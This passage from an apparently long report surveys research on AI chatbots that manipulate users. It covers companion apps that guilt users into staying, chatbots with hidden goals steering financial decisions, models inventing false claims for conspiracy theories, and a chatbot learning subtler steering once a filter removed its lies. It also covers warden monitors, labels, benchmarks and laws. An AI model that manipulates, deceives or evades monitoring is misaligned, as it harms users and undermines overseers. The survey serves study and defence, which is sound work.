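People's knowledge of their own feelings gives them some protection. Suppose each user's sense of whether they need support is right 60% of the time. To convince even those who feel fine, the chatbot can falsely tell only about 29% of the users who don't need support that they do, and engagement falls to 50%. This protection would weaken if people came to rely on the chatbot to tell them how they feel.

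### Benefit and choice

Many users would object that their companions help them and that they know they are talking to software. There is good evidence of short-term benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested an empathetic chatbot. One 15-minute conversation with it reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* The young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) valued a partner who was always available, didn't judge them and didn't make them feel like a burden.

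Longer trials have had mixed, less encouraging results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health after 21 days. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Talking to a supportive chatbot improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence diary entry, while texting another student did reduce it. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people also need to give support, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

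The results may differ for people with fewer alternatives. Students have plenty of opportunities to meet others, and the people in the French trial talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. An isolated older person who seeks out a companion might benefit more. A companion can also be useful without pressuring people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of Flourish, the app that never pressured users to stay, students reported small improvements in loneliness and belonging.

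People may not knowingly choose these relationships. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes a study of Character.AI users in which only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% called their chatbot a friend, companion or romantic partner. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they wanted companionship, but others probably became attached to a chatbot they had started using for fun.

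Some users also struggle to stop using chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use, including some about people who had tried to quit and relapsed. This sample can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for people who described it. The paper also quotes a message that Character.AI showed people who were about to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

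Someone can freely choose a companion chatbot and still object to this emotional pressure. Most of the people who kept replying to Jessie had already decided to leave.

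## What protects people, and how well it works

Simon and Altay expect people and institutions to adapt to persuasive AI, much as they adapted to advertising. Researchers have started to test whether it helps to change how a chatbot behaves, warn its users, or teach them how it works. Governments have begun to ban some kinds of manipulation, but many of these rules are too new to have shown results.

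### Instructing a chatbot to be accurate

A developer can try to stop a chatbot from misleading people by instructing it to be accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, for example that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and, except in the third experiment, allowed it to make things up.

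GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it. With its usual safeguards, it raised belief by 11.9 points or lowered it by 12.9. In the third experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The fourth experiment compared four other leading models of the time.

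| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, while the other three newer models usually followed theirs. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but most hadn't.

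The accuracy instruction worked partly by stopping GPT-4o from arguing for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could do this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so checking its claims one by one wouldn't have exposed the problem.

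A fraudster would also leave the instruction out. A chatbot can flatter people or make them feel guilty about leaving without making claims a fact-checker could test, so accuracy does little to prevent the behaviour that the incentive view predicts.

### Correcting false beliefs

After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than they were at the start. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard, whereas in ordinary life usually nobody else knows what a chatbot has told someone.

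People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after talking with a chatbot, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. When a chatbot argued for it, the share rose by at most 9 points with any model, which could have been chance.

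Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to sway. People may learn to be more careful with experience, which would support Simon and Altay, but frequent users could also differ from others in ways unrelated to experience.

### A second model that watches the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people a "warden", a second language model that reads their conversation with another model and privately warns them of possible manipulation. The warden can't block the other model's messages or access its hidden reasoning.

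In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which business strategy to present, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant to their files. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal. The investment adviser, for instance, promoted a fund that was worse for the participant but paid a high broker's fee. People made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped most with the investment, where the rate fell by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the 19-point fall could have been due to chance.

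The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision it recommended. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Let p be the share of conversations that are manipulative. If every bad decision matters equally, the warden does more good than harm when

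0.35p > 0.086(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 20%. If only 20 in 1,000 conversations were manipulative, wardens would prevent about 7 bad decisions and put people off good advice about 84 times. This probably overstates the cost, because people who refused the honest coding assistant full access to a folder typically offered it the particular files it needed, which may have been wiser. But it suggests that a warden makes more sense for someone talking to a lender's chatbot than for someone asking about the weather.

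The results are more encouraging about the advantage view, because they suggest that a protector can help even when it is less capable than the system trying to steer people. If it had to be equally capable, people would always be at risk from the newest models. In the human study, the warden was an older and weaker model than the adversary. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations with language models as the users. The adversary reached its goal in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. Simulated users were poor stand-ins for real ones in this study, so the exact figures may not apply to real people.

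Nobody had trained these adversaries to evade a warden. If a company rewarded its chatbot for sales while a warden monitored it, the chatbot might learn forms of manipulation that wardens don't detect. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments similarly learned subtler steering when a filter removed its obvious lies. A warden also has to read everything the user writes, so the researchers suggest running it on the user's device to protect their privacy.

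### Labelling manipulative messages

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested labels inside the chat. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice, and the chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed them whether that reply used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden aim it might serve.

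People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. Those with the labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

This was close to a best case, because the labels came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, it chose which tactic to use, if any, and the interface displayed that choice. A commercial chatbot wouldn't report its own manipulation. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, and a language model scored 0.01 to 0.11 with them. The warden didn't need such detailed labels, since it only had to decide whether a warning was worth sending.

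Everyone who saw the labels also saw the notice, so the experiment can't show how much a simple warning would have done on its own. The experiment also didn't test the labels with an honest chatbot, so it didn't measure their false alarms, as was done for wardens.

Even with the labels, people carried on without resisting in 40.5% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. When they did resist, they mostly disputed what it said, or asked it to be more specific or offer alternatives. The labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice.

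### Teaching people how a chatbot learns

People can take what they have learned into risky conversations where no label or warden is present. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) made a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate good answers, and then pick which of two answers a reward model would score higher. A score rises or falls with each choice. Players also see examples of how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

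The researchers had 274 Americans either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Immediately afterwards, each person talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels and marked some as "Featured". The game multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 0.58. If 50% of people would otherwise have gone along with the chatbot, about 37% would after playing. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.96, so the benefit may be large or barely noticeable.

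Whether all of this was protection is also debatable, because fewer people who had played the game gave money even when the request was a legitimate one for Save the Children. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than non-players did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Players may have become more discerning, but these averages come from small groups. Fan and colleagues would need to repeat the test weeks later to find out whether the lesson lasts.

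### Telling good influence from bad

A protective measure works poorly if it also makes people ignore good advice, so testers need a way to tell legitimate influence from manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and answers the same questions again. If talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions in similar ways, that is some evidence that its influence is legitimate.

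The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, without instructing the models to persuade anyone. Most discussed policies from earlier deliberative polls, 65 proposals in all, and the rest talked about travel. Average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls, but only among people who had discussed the policies. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gap was about the same after the chatbot conversations as before.

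A chatbot could pass this test by leading people to the same conclusions dishonestly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people's opinions can change in similar ways for different reasons, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The method also needs a poll for comparison, and none exists for questions such as whether a particular person should take out a loan. Because it compares averages, it could easily miss a chatbot that manipulates only 2% of users.

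In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for manipulative tactics instead. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, including requests for emotional support and shopping advice, and ran each one with 13 models. GPT-4o played the user and also judged every conversation, scoring it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, such as false urgency, invented evidence and encouraging dependence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative. DeepSeek's tactics changed considerably when the researchers changed its instructions, which fits the evidence from Sabour and colleagues that a chatbot's goal matters a great deal.

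The simulated users are a weakness. They gave in most when a model used emotional blackmail, whereas the real people in Google DeepMind's experiments were less likely to change their beliefs when a model appealed to fear or guilt. The judge may also be a weakness, because a language model did badly at identifying tactics for the DISARM team. Yue and colleagues also had people score 1,680 of the conversations, which helps, but those people were judging messages to a simulated user.

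### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is a system's objective or only its effect. They are relevant to the incentive view because a company can't escape them just by saying that it wanted something else.

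The thresholds are high, however. The distortion must be material and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the ban on manipulative techniques, the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. A chatbot might meet these conditions if it pushed someone short of rent money into a ruinous loan. Keeping someone talking to a companion chatbot for another minute after they said goodbye almost certainly wouldn't, even if the chatbot did this a million times a day across all its users.

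It is also hard to prove what someone would otherwise have decided without a randomised comparison, which usually only the company can run.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that makers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the Act. The code treats harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks that companies with the most capable models should assess. Companies have considerable freedom in how they assess it, and OpenAI and Google have taken different approaches.

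### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI included persuasion among the risks it tracked in its first Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the change a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive, and who wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside the company defended the change, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release. Researchers have since measured persuasion many times, but a laboratory test before release may still be a poor guide to everyday use, where Velez and colleagues found much weaker effects than in a single open conversation.

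OpenAI addresses manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian law and the EU code. The document lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It sets risk levels for the other three but not for manipulation, where it prefers to monitor how people use its models after release. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of a model's hacking ability, not its persuasiveness.

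Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this, and it later published Akbulut and colleagues' experiments.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that reaches the threshold. The company may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, since releasing another would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. The 2026 version also added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks earlier, but none for manipulation.

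These thresholds mainly address the advantage view, because they are based on how persuasive a model could become. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning something other people do with its models. A chatbot that learned to flatter its users because flattery earned good ratings wouldn't come near a threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour are more relevant to that problem, but the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that a company can miss it when its own tests reward the wrong behaviour.

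### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have gone further in restricting what chatbots do to keep people attached. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. These include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies must check users' ages and offer at least one way to do so without government ID.

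*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law. Penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. This gives companies a financial reason to remove a banned feature even if it increases engagement. Most of the other measures don't create that incentive. For example, a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to add a safeguard that advises people to leave.

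In September, California enacted laws that require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An audit could reveal a chatbot that treats vulnerable users differently, but only if the auditors can examine real conversations and what the company rewards in training.

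States can also use older laws. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Such lawsuits matter for adults because the new rules in New York and California mostly protect children and give little help to, for example, an adult who keeps apologising to an AI companion for wanting to leave.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers could then estimate its effect by comparing 17-year-old users with those who have just turned 18, unless companies remove the banned features for everyone.
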